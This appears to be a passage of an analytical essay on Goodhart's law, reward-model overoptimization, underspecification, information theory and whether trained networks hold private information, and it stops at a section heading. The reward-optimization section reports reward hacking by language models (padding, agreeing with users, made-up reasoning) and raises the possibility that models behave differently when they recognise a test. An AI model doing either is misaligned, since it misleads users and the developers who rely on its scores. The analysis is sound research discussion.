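In the shrinkage formula, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, so the evaluator may be disappointed but should still take the top candidate. That result depends on the errors being normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that it can fail when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. They keep the model M = G + error, with G and the error independent, and study what happens as the evaluator accepts a smaller and smaller share of the candidates.

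With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the accepted candidates does fall toward zero, but extremely slowly. It is different when the errors follow a power law, under which very large errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under the normal distribution. Suppose that true quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and that the error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)⁴, for any x above 0.1. The evaluator accepts everything that scores above some bar:

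| Bar | Share of candidates accepted | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 81 million | 0.54 |

The average quality of all the candidates is 0.5, so at the highest bar the evaluator does hardly better than picking at random. To clear a bar of 1.1, a perfect candidate needs an error of at least 0.1, which it is certain to have, while a worthless one needs an error of at least 1.1. This makes the perfect candidate about 14,600 times as likely to pass. At a bar of 10, they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the perfect candidate is only about one and a half times as likely to pass. If the errors were normally distributed, its advantage would keep growing as the bar rose.

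Among candidates that clear a high bar, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. Under a power law, errors above a large threshold exceed it on average by a fixed proportion of the threshold, which is one third in the example. At a bar of 2, worthless candidates need an error of at least 2 to get through, so those that do score 2.67 on average. Perfect candidates need an error of only 1, so those that get through average 2.33.

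El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever he has already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measure had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating such a simple example as strong evidence about real systems.

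The theorems mostly assume that a candidate's error has nothing to do with its quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. If both are normal and a is larger than b, expected quality still rises with the bar, at the rate

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

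which is the shrinkage fraction again when c is zero. They call this benign. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to go with the poorest candidates, and there harder selection pushes expected quality down to its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so an evaluator who knows only how common large errors are can't predict how bad things will get.

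None of these results gives any candidate information or a motive. They are all consequences of how the errors are distributed.

### Networks with the same score

An evaluator can catch the optimizer's curse by testing the winner again. In the example with 100 candidates and a top score of 3.5, a second score with a fresh error would average 1.8. Held-out tests serve much the same purpose, but they didn't reveal the weld network's reliance on tint because its 98% score was not due to luck.

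*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard breakdown of a trained network's extra loss, compared with the best possible rule, into three errors. Approximation error arises because a network of a given design can't represent every rule, optimization error because training stops short of the best weights for its data, and estimation error because the data are only a sample of the world. The weld network's fault is mainly an estimation error, so more thorough training on the same photographs would not remove it and might entrench it. The paper mentions a similar case, a network that learned to associate foliage with insects and can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

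D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the general problem, underspecification, in work first circulated in 2020. A training set usually doesn't determine a unique solution, so networks that do equally well on the test can behave differently in use. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) takes up their argument and concludes that anyone who cares how a network will behave in new situations has to study its internal structure as well as its performance.

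Whether a firm gets a network that uses cracks or one that uses tint may depend only on the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting weights. This variation also affects research on medical images. One estimate was that 86% of papers on classifying such images ran a more than 5% risk of wrongly claiming that their method beat another, but it left out underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to add the variation between seeds, and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim an improvement, since two copies of the same method can also differ significantly.

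Underspecification is a clearer case of nobody knowing the truth than the optimizer's curse is. The firm can't tell which solution it has, and the random seed that determined the solution contains no information about welds.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They use its output as the score because asking people about every answer would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model gets better at earning this score.

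Collecting human judgments is expensive, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This was the gold model, and its score was the truth by construction. It chose between the two answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and most of these choices were used to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion weights. The paper then optimized against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to make answers with high proxy scores more likely.

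The proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described this with a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

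where α and β depend on things such as the size of the proxy. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score would peak when the experimenter kept the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage.

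Two results suggest that the gold score could fall without the language model knowing anything about the proxy's weaknesses. First, the gold score fell under best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and so can't have trained it on what the proxy overrates. Second, when a language model of 6 billion weights replaced one of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. If the model's knowledge of the proxy had caused the gap, a more capable model might be expected to produce a wider one. The second result is weak evidence, because the experiment covered only two sizes.

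Gao and colleagues sorted their results by the four forms of Goodhart's law. Under the assumptions of the shrinkage formula, the regressional form can't explain the fall in quality, because expected quality always rises with the score. They attributed most of the fall to the extremal form. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They expected no adversarial effect because their models, of the GPT-3 generation, were not capable enough. That judgement may not extend to models that can recognise a test.

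Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they suspected this result was sensitive to their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the benefit of such a penalty depends on the tail of the reward model's error. If the tail is light, a developer who loosens the penalty can in principle reach any level of true value. If it is heavy, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while providing no more true value than the original model.

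The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had errors consistent with a light tail. This is somewhat reassuring about the catastrophic case, but less so about the ordinary decline that Gao and colleagues measured. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues' result assumes that the error is independent of true value, which is unlikely if a reward model overrates particular kinds of bad answer.

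Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines with methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It attributes the declines to habits that raise a score without improving the answer, such as padding, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the artificial set-up with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A formula based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well. That square root grows by only about 40% over the whole range.

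The peak is visible in these experiments because the experimenters decided what would count as the truth. A developer who has only the proxy sees a score that keeps improving. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far developers optimize it, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are right that the point is hard to locate. But they also treat severe harm as the plausible default under strong optimization, which the theorems don't establish. In the theorems, the outcome depends on the errors, and the tails looked light where Kwa and colleagues measured them.

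### Why training does not collapse like a market

Selecting by an imperfect score and buying in Akerlof's car market both leave someone with worse goods than they would like, but scepticism affects the two cases differently. An evaluator who understands the optimizer's curse will expect 1.8 from a candidate with a score of 3.5. Her lower expectation doesn't change the candidate's average value of 1.8 or remove any of the other 99 candidates. Sceptical car buyers, however, lower their offers, which drives the best cars out of the market.

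A network's possible weight settings remain available after training, unlike sellers who leave a market and return only for a better price. If the weld firm photographs some welds under white lamps and trains again, the new photographs make training more likely to select settings that make the network's output depend on cracks.

The harm also differs from the harm in Akerlof's market, where the loss consists of sales that never happen. His buyers are suitably suspicious, and their suspicion can make the market collapse. With the weld network, the sale happens and the loss comes later, when cracked welds pass inspection. An imperfect score does the most damage when people take it at face value.

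Competition between firms on public tests is more like a market, because firms do respond to the terms. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and a growing set of benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. Each developer has six numbers that represent its abilities in reasoning, coding, safety and so on. Each benchmark weights these abilities in a certain way, and each group of customers has its own needs. The benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than the average customer does.

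The developers start with a rough idea of each benchmark's weights and improve it by comparing the scores they expected with the scores they got. As they learn which investments raise scores fastest, scores and customer satisfaction can diverge. A version of the optimizer's curse is also built in. A developer's published score on a benchmark is the highest of its noisy results so far, so its published scores would gradually rise even if its abilities never changed.

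Dave and colleagues then made the benchmarks' questions and weights private. This narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and acknowledge that its set-up partly defines the gap. It is therefore better evidence that such a mechanism is possible than that real markets work this way.

### Whether a bare gap is an asymmetry

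No actor in this simulation can see the benchmarks' true weights, yet Dave and colleagues attribute the gap between scores and satisfaction to the "information architecture" rather than to anyone's strategy. This is close to the view that a hidden quality can do the same damage as an information asymmetry even when no party is informed. Someone who buys a bad network loses the same amount whether or not the seller knew it was bad. Finkelstein and Poterba's conclusion about annuities also suggests this view.

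The name "information asymmetry" also has a formal argument behind it. The measure gives the same score to some states that differ in true quality, which one could call an asymmetry between the world and the measure.

That usage, though, would also count the gap between a person's weight and the reading on a bathroom scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram as an information asymmetry, along with the error of every other inexact instrument. Economists already have plainer terms for this, such as measurement error, and they keep "private information" for cases with a player who can act on it. The simulation isn't a pure case of a gap without knowers, because its developers privately estimate what the benchmarks reward and invest accordingly.

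An error in Smith and Winkler's paper shows what the word "asymmetry" adds. The paper appeared in March 2006 with a figure of 0.22 that should have been 0.54. Smith and Winkler believed the figure, so they were no better informed than their readers. Tim Nieman, who worked at a consulting firm, noticed the error and told them, and they published a correction in February 2007. Nieman's discovery didn't change how much the figure misled anyone who relied on it. If "asymmetry" means the harm, it was there from the start, but if it means a difference in what the parties know, it began when Nieman noticed the error and ended when he told Smith and Winkler.

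The narrower usage seems better because it marks a difference in what people could do. Until Nieman noticed the error, people could find it only by checking the simulation, but afterwards they could ask Nieman.

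## Carrying information and acting on it

Smith and Winkler's paper contained an error that Tim Nieman later noticed. Anyone could have worked out the right figure from the paper's description of the options and the estimates, so in one sense the information was there from the beginning, though nobody had it. Something similar may be true of a network with an internal state that correlates with a fault its evaluator has missed. But a network also produces outputs, so we also need to ask whether that state affects them.

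### Information in bits

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another on average. Claude Shannon worked out the mathematics in 1948 while studying how much of a message gets through a noisy channel, such as a telephone line.

Suppose that half the welds in a batch are cracked. Whether a given weld is cracked is a hidden bit, Q, with an uncertainty of

H(Q) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

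An indicator, S, lights up for 90% of the cracked welds and 10% of the sound ones. Someone who looks at it still has some doubt, but the odds are now nine to one instead of even, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(Q | S) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Q; S) = H(Q) − H(Q | S) ≈ 0.53 bits

An indicator that was right 75% of the time would carry 0.19 bits, and one that was right 99% of the time would carry 0.92 bits. One that was always wrong would carry a full bit, since anyone who knew it was always wrong could reverse it.

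The formula gives the same answer if you swap Q and S, so the weld carries as much information about the indicator as the indicator does about the weld. The formula also has no term for a reader, so the mutual information is still 0.53 bits if the indicator sits in a locked cupboard.

### Information that nobody receives

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske used Shannon's mathematics as the starting point for a theory of knowledge. He regards information as an objective commodity that depends on how events are connected, not on whether anyone receives it. In *Epistemology and Information*, he gives the example of a tree stump whose twenty rings carried the information that the tree was twenty years old even before anyone knew what rings mean. "Information doesn't need conscious beings to exist, but knowledge does," he writes. On his account, knowledge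 is belief caused by information, so it needs a believer.

Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, whereas Dretske wanted to say what a particular signal reveals. He imagines eight employees who randomly choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with the name. Eight equally likely outcomes make log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if the memos are always right, all 3 bits reach the employer. If two of the eight are called Herman, though, a quarter of the memos will read "Herman", and each of those leaves 1 bit of doubt, while the others leave none. The employer then receives 2.75 bits on average, but can't tell from a memo that reads "Herman" which of the two has the job.

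Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, therefore defines the content of a signal separately. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 but P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske has two reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, information could be lost along a chain even though every link carried it. A copy could match the original with a probability of 0.91, and a copy of that copy could match the first copy with a probability of 0.91, but the second copy might match the original with a probability of only about 0.83. Second, he thinks that nobody can know a ball is red just because it came from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white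 ones.

This is a very high standard. The indicator that is right 90% of the time would never carry the information that a weld is cracked, and even a tree sometimes skips a ring in a bad year. Dretske responds by considering only relevant alternatives and ignoring far-fetched possibilities. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) develops this idea in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. The statistical sense of carrying information is more useful for networks, because their inner states are seldom infallible, and in that sense the indicator's 0.53 bits is a fair amount.

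Dretske's point that coincidence is not enough for carrying information is still worth keeping. The thermometer in his room carries information about the temperature there but not next door, even if both rooms are equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if the room next door cooled down. In the weld firm's photographs, the tint of the light correlated with cracks only because of which workshops had supplied the pictures. Anyone who computed mutual information from that sample would find plenty, but it would disappear if the pictures were taken under white lamps.

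### Knowledge in unread books

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Karl Popper (1968) distinguishes physical objects, states of mind and the objective contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. He calls these contents "knowledge without a knower". To show how much they matter, he imagines that all machines disappear, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them. Civilisation gets going again after much suffering if the libraries survive, but if they disappear too, it doesn't re-emerge for many millennia.

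Popper's most relevant example is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper holds that each figure still contains objective knowledge because somebody could in principle decipher it.

Popper and Dretske disagree about more than the word "knowledge". Popper counts a false theory in a library as part of objective knowledge, but for Dretske the theory carries no information that things are as it describes them. Popper's condition is also stricter in one way, since it requires contents that someone could understand, and tree rings contain neither a theory nor an argument.

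A file of network weights might pass Popper's test if somebody could decipher it, but the test concerns what a reader could learn from the file. Popper himself grants that an idea could have influenced the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's inventions only through Brouwer's own acquaintance with it. An unread table doesn't lead anyone to ask a higher price or keep a good car off the market. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) objects that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role he gave to the people who criticise it. Whether or not that objection holds, knowledge in Popper's sense doesn't supply an informed party.

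### Too common, and never false

Carrying information is a very weak condition, because things depend on one another nearly everywhere. The photograph of a weld carries information about the crack, and so might an X-ray plate in a drawer, or the record of how much current the welding machine drew that morning. A network's activations, A, depend on the weld only through the photograph, P, so they can't carry more about it than the photograph does:

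I(Q; A) ≤ I(Q; P)

A network's activations will often carry some information about cracks even before training, when the weights are still random, so finding it there shows rather little by itself. How much of it an observer with limited computing power could extract is a separate question.

The problem remains under Dretske's stricter definition. As he points out, a signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. So a state generally carries more than one piece of information.

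His definition also requires information to be true. He writes that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. When the weld network passes a cracked weld as sound, its inner state may carry the true information that the lamps are white, but it can't carry the information that the weld is sound. The definition therefore can't account for the network's mistake, which is what the factory would want explained.

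Dretske's own solution is that a structure in the brain can acquire, through learning, the role of carrying a certain kind of information. If a later instance of the structure fails in that role, the result is a false belief. Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, are similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A thing's function is usually what it was selected for doing. On such a theory, one could say that the tint-sensitive part of the weld network has the function of indicating cracks, because training kept it for that, and that it misrepresents the welds in the factory with white lamps.

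### Content that a system cannot use

Rob Cummins and four co-authors argue in *Representation and unexploited content* that a representation can have content that the system containing it is currently unable to exploit, and that teleosemantics misses this. A review of the book containing their essay, *Teleosemantics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the idea with a hiker's map. A hiker who doesn't understand contour lines can still use the map to find that the village is north of the lake. The map also shows heights, but he can't read them.

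Cummins and his co-authors think that brains must be in this position as well. Selection can favour a brain state for carrying some useful content only if the state already carries it, so the content must come before the function. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that a useful correspondence with the world comes first, and becomes content only once it has a function. The reviewer notes that Cummins and his co-authors use "content" for what their opponents would tend to call information or correspondence, and that they don't fully consider how content in this sense could explain error. So the dispute is partly over the word "content". Both sides can accept that a correspondence may exist in a system before anything in the system uses it.

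The same issue came up early in research on neural networks, then called connectionist networks. In 1987 Paul Smolensky devised a way for patterns of activity across a network's units to represent the structure of a phrase. For several years afterwards, researchers did not know how far a network could use the structure represented this way.

A very small network shows how a hidden layer can separate two classes while the output ignores the difference. Let t be 1 if the light is yellow and 0 if it is white, and let c be 1 if the weld is cracked and 0 if it is sound. The network has two hidden units,

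h₁ = t + c and h₂ = t − c + 1

and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 2. A positive output means "cracked".

| Light | Weld | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Cracked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | Sound | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| White | Cracked | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White | Sound | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both hidden units respond to the crack, and both affect the output. But a crack raises h₁ by as much as it lowers h₂, so their sum depends only on the light. If the four cases are equally common, the hidden layer carries 1 bit about the crack and the output carries none. A researcher who probed the hidden layer would find that h₁ − h₂ separates cracked welds from sound ones perfectly.

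If the output were h₁ − h₂, the same hidden layer would let the network detect cracks perfectly. Training might never make that change. If every cracked weld in the training photographs has yellow light and every sound one has white light, only the first and last rows of the table occur, and the two formulas give the same output on each of those rows.

### What counts as use

A system uses information about a fact when its behaviour varies with an internal state because that state tracks the fact. The small network carries information about cracks but doesn't use it. If a researcher gave the network a photograph of a cracked weld under white lamps and changed the hidden values from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, the values for a sound weld, the output would stay at −1.

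The word "because" excludes another kind of case. The gentle driver's fondness for his car was correlated with a good gearbox, and it affected his asking price. But he would be just as fond of the car if gentle driving had no effect on gearboxes. For him to be using information about the gearbox, his fondness would have to affect his price because of its connection with the gearbox, whether through learning, selection or design. By the same standard, the original weld network uses information about tint but not about cracks. Training gave tint its influence because tint matched the labels, but that match was an accident of the sample.

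People use information in this sense without being aware of it. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) describes someone walking down a busy street, whose eyes and brain track the path and the people nearby and adjust each step accordingly. He considers this a kind of reasoning, or something very like it, and sets consciousness aside as a separate problem.

Information that a system uses also meets the game theorists' partition test for private information, and this can be shown without referring to belief or awareness. Suppose the evaluator's measure is the same in two states of the world, s and t, but the system's internal state is different in each. If the system's behaviour depends on that internal state, it can act differently in s and t, while an evaluator who has only the measure must treat them alike.

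The gain from acting on a distinction is easy to measure. Suppose that matching the hidden bit scores 1 and failing to match it scores 0. A system that follows the indicator and matches the bit 90% of the time scores 0.9 on average. A system that ignores the indicator averages 0.5, and so does one that contains the indicator but whose behavior doesn't depend on it.

A player also needs something to gain or lose. A mindless system can have this if some process favours certain behaviours over others because of their results. For example, bacteria whose behaviour doesn't suit their circumstances leave fewer descendants. The player's behaviour must also be a move in the game that the evaluator is playing, such as offering a car for sale. So if a system is a player, using information is enough to make that information private, but it isn't necessary, since the gentle driver passes the partition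 test without using it.

### The squid and its bacteria

Biologists have applied the economics of hidden quality to organisms that nobody would credit with beliefs. In *Let the Right One In*, Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues (2011) study how a host gets good partners when it can't tell good from bad beforehand. Their main example is a bobtail squid that houses glowing bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in a light organ. The squid feeds the bacteria, and their light may help it by removing the shadow it would cast in moonlight. Producing light takes about 20% of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that don't glow grow faster in the laboratory. Yet researchers have found only glowing strains in the light organs.

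The bacteria don't glow before they enter, so the squid has no signal to go by. But its light organ is rich in enzymes that turn oxygen into compounds poisonous to bacteria. Bacteria that glow have a protection that dark ones lack, because the reaction that makes their light uses up oxygen and so prevents the poison from forming.

Archetti and colleagues treat this as screening, the method by which an uninformed party sets terms that only suitable partners will accept. In their simplest model, half the bacteria are good partners and half are bad, and living free is worth 0.8 to either kind. Entering an undemanding host is worth 1. A demanding host imposes a cost, which leaves a good bacterium with 0.9 and a bad one with 0.2, so only the good ones gain by entering. The host gets 1 from a good partner, 0.4 from a bad one and 0.8 if it has none, and being demanding costs it 0.05. An undemanding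 host takes in both kinds and averages 0.7, while a demanding one averages

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.85

The arrangement depends on one side moving before the other. If both moved at once, a host would save 0.05 by being undemanding, whatever the bacteria did.

For the model to apply, whether a bacterium enters has to depend on its type. A single bacterium might have a mechanism that links making light to swimming toward squid. Or, over many generations, natural selection might make genes for staying away common in dark strains and rare in glowing ones. Archetti and colleagues mean this slower process when they write that natural selection takes the place of rationality. It would still count as using information, since the genes would affect behaviour and would have spread because they occurred in dark bacteria.

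Archetti and colleagues doubt that the squid's light organ works as a sieve, in which glowing and dark bacteria swim in alike and the dark ones die. A sieve would give the squid good partners without any bacterium having acted on information about its type. But the glowing species is rare in seawater, so taking in everything would fill the organ almost entirely with the wrong bacteria, and in fact the organ empties before *Vibrio fischeri* colonises it. They also note that the bacteria swim up a duct against a current that the squid produces, so entering takes some effort.

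The effort bacteria put into swimming doesn't show whether they act on information, since dark mutants might swim just as hard. Either account could explain why mutants that can't produce normal light are three to four times worse at colonising squid. Archetti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether dark strains evolved to stay away. They suggest letting bacteria evolve alongside squid that don't produce the poison, and expect dark strains that colonise squid to appear. But dark strains would also get in if the poison had only been filtering them out. A dark strain that gradually stopped swimming toward ordinary squid would be better evidence that the bacteria use the information.

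The same doubt applies to their example of ants that live on acacia trees. Ants that protect their tree occupy at least 95% of the trees in two species that provide plenty of food and housing. In two species that provide less, ants that do nothing for the tree occupy about half. But queens of both kinds may settle on a tree that provides plenty, where the protective colony grows faster and kills its rivals. The pattern therefore looks at least as much like filtering by competition as like a choice.

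Screening also needs a supply of both kinds of partner. If every bacterium glowed, H(Q) would be zero and there would be nothing to screen for. *Maintenance of variation in mutualism by screening* (Archetti, 2019) addresses the puzzle that steady selection for good partners should use up the variation it acts on.

### Signals without understanding

Brian Skyrms studied how signals can acquire information among senders and receivers that understand nothing, most fully in his book *Signals* (2010). He built on a game that the philosopher David Lewis devised. In the game, the world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender observes the state and sends signal A or signal B, and a receiver observes the signal and performs one of two acts. If the act suits the state, both succeed. At the start, neither signal is related to either state.

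In one version, the players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with one A ball and one B ball in it. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball to decide what to do and, after a success, puts it back with another of the same kind. If the first success comes from sending A in state 1, the sender's chance of sending A in that state rises from a half to two thirds, and so does the receiver's chance of answering A with the right act for that state. The signal now carries about 0.02 bits of information on the state.

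That small imbalance tends to grow. In state 2, sending A now succeeds only a third of the time, while sending B still succeeds half the time, so B tends to become more likely in that state. Skyrms and three co-authors proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states, this kind of learning ends in perfect signalling with probability 1, and the signal then carries the full bit. With more states, or when one state is much more common than the other, the players can get stuck short of perfect signalling.

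The sender must be able to do different things in different states, and the receiver must be able to respond differently to different signals. Success must also make both more likely to repeat what they did. The sender then has private information about the state in the game theorists' sense, though it may be a bacterium or a few lines of code. The game works well because sender and receiver succeed together. If the sender gained from the receiver's mistakes, the receiver could do better by ignoring the signal, and selection might gradually remove the information the signal carried.

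Skyrms also allows for misleading signals. He defines a signal's content as how it changes the probability of each state, so a signal can raise the probability of a state other than the actual one. This lets us describe mistakes in terms of information alone, without Dretske's requirement of certainty.

### A car, a tree, a bacterium and a seller

The difference between carrying information and using it puts some familiar cases in order:

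| Case | Hidden quality | Carries information about it | Uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective car | Worn gearbox | Yes, as metal filings in the oil | No |
| Tree | Age | Yes, in its rings | No |
| Bacterium | Whether it can glow | Yes, in its genes | If its strain evolved to enter or stay away accordingly |
| Human seller | Worn gearbox | Yes, in his memory | Yes, when he sets his price |

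The car has no private information, though a mechanic could get some by draining the oil. An engineer could build a car that uses information about its gearbox, for instance by limiting its speed when a sensor detects overheating. That car still wouldn't have private information in a sale, because it makes no decisions in the sale, and its reduced speed might well reveal the fault.

The number of rings in a tree likewise doesn't affect what the tree does. Many trees do respond to day length, by growing or dropping their leaves. Because the same tree can use information about the season while only carrying information about its age, asking whether the tree as a whole is informed isn't useful.

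The bacterium is the important case because its classification depends on evidence. If a bacterium's type affects whether it tries to enter, the host faces private information in the same formal sense as a car buyer does. If the light organ merely kills bacteria that can't glow, the host filters them well but has no informed partner.

### Whether this is only a manner of speaking

Someone might object that "private information" is a metaphor here. Archetti and colleagues write that a host knows less about its partner than the partner knows about itself. The objector would reply that a bacterium knows nothing, and that a biologist could describe the same events in terms of genes, oxygen and survival, so attributing information to the bacterium adds only an economist's vocabulary.

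The objection is fair for tree rings, because once someone has described how the rings form and correlate with age, saying that the tree has information about its age adds nothing. But when a system uses information, saying that it has that information implies something about what would happen if the terms changed, and this implication can be false.

In a second model by Archetti and colleagues, a host benefits from both kinds of partner, so it offers two deals, one with high effort and a large reward and one with low effort and a small reward. Suppose an effort of e lowers a good partner's payoff by e² and a poor partner's by 2e², each unit of effort is worth 4 to the host, and either kind of partner could get a payoff of 1 by living free. If the two kinds are equally common, the host does best to offer 5.44 for an effort of 2 and 1.89 for an effort of 0.67. The poor partner ends up with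 1 and the good partner with 1.44, because the good partner could have taken the easy deal and the host has to make the hard one at least as attractive.

The extra 0.44 is what economists call an informational rent. A host that could tell the partners apart would not have to give it up. Nor would a host whose partners differed in quality but couldn't respond to the deals on offer. Whether a partner uses information about its type therefore affects how much the host must give up to deal with it, and this effect is measurable in principle. A biologist could describe the result without the word "information", but would still have to say that entry depends on type, which is what the word stands for here.

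The thin definition doesn't imply belief, an intention to hide anything, or the ability to adapt immediately. A car owner can adapt as soon as buyers change what they look for, but a strain of bacteria that faces a new demand has to wait for the right mutation and may die out first.

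## Whether a network can hold information that its trainers lack

A firm can look up every number in a network it has trained, whereas a squid can't inspect its bacteria one by one. The firm also has the photographs, training program and random seed that produced those numbers. It is hard to see how the network could hold any information that the firm lacks.

### The argument from full access

Let D stand for the training data, s for the random seed and T for the training program. The finished weights are then

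W = T(D, s)

The firm has everything on the right of this equation, and it also has W. A column of figures determines its total, so the total gives no new information to someone who has the column and can add. In the same way, the firm's files determine the weights, so the network has no information that the firm lacks.

The reasoning relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that Q is any fact of interest, that X is some data, and that Y is the result of a calculation on X alone. Then

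I(Q; Y) ≤ I(Q; X)

The proof adds up what X and Y together reveal about Q, in either order:

I(Q; X) + I(Q; Y | X) = I(Q; Y) + I(Q; X | Y)

I(Q; Y | X) is the information Y adds about Q once X is known. It is zero because Y is calculated from X, possibly with random numbers that have nothing to do with Q. I(Q; X | Y) can't be negative, so I(Q; Y) can't exceed I(Q; X). A network's activations therefore can't carry more information about a weld than the photograph does.

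The argument also works with the game theorists' partitions. If the firm would have identical files in two states of the world, it would also have identical networks in both. So the trained network's partition can't separate states that the firm's files don't separate.

### What the trainers hold

The equation for W isn't quite true in practice. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. When thousands of processors work in parallel, the order can vary between runs, so the same data and seed can produce slightly different weights. But the argument depends only on the firm having the weights, and the weights it saves include any effects of rounding. If the firm starts from a network that another company trained on pictures it never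 shared, the saved weights also include whatever those pictures contributed.

The argument is weaker in its use of the word "has". The weld firm has 50,000 photographs on its disk, and together they show that cracks go with yellow light. Sorting them by the colour of the light and counting the cracked welds in each pile would make the problem obvious, but looking at each photograph for five seconds would take nearly 70 hours. Until someone does this, nobody at the firm can act on the information.

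"The firm" also refers to many people. Suppose the clerk who collected the photographs knows that nearly all the cracked welds came from one workshop, and an electrician knows that this workshop has yellow lamps. Neither can infer alone that cracks go with yellow light, but together they could. Computer scientists use the term "distributed knowledge" for what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Training brings together facts that no employee has connected.

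The argument therefore shows that the trained network contains no information that is missing from the firm's files. But an asymmetry like the one in Akerlof's market depends on what information each side can act on, and the firm can't necessarily act on information just because it is in its files.

### Information that arrives in use

Even the claim about files fails once the network is at work in a factory. This morning's photograph, P, is not among the firm's files, so the data-processing inequality limits the activations only to the information that the weights and P together carry. An internal state that tracks cracks then carries information about this morning's weld that no computation could extract from the firm's files.

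Someone other than the trainers may have the information. The factory owns the camera and could keep the pictures. If it doesn't, the network's activations may briefly be the only record of what the camera saw. Similarly, a language model may read a contract that its user has on file but its developer never sees. During a test, the evaluator usually supplies the inputs and so has the same information, although a system that can search the web may collect some inputs of its own.

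A network in use can receive information relevant to how well it works. The weld network's error rate depends on the colour of the factory's lamps. The firm doesn't know that the lamps are white, but the network's activations respond to white light. The network therefore holds information about its working conditions that its trainers don't have in any sense. It doesn't use this information as a warning, because nothing in training connected the colour of the light with the chance of error.

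### Two people and the number 8051

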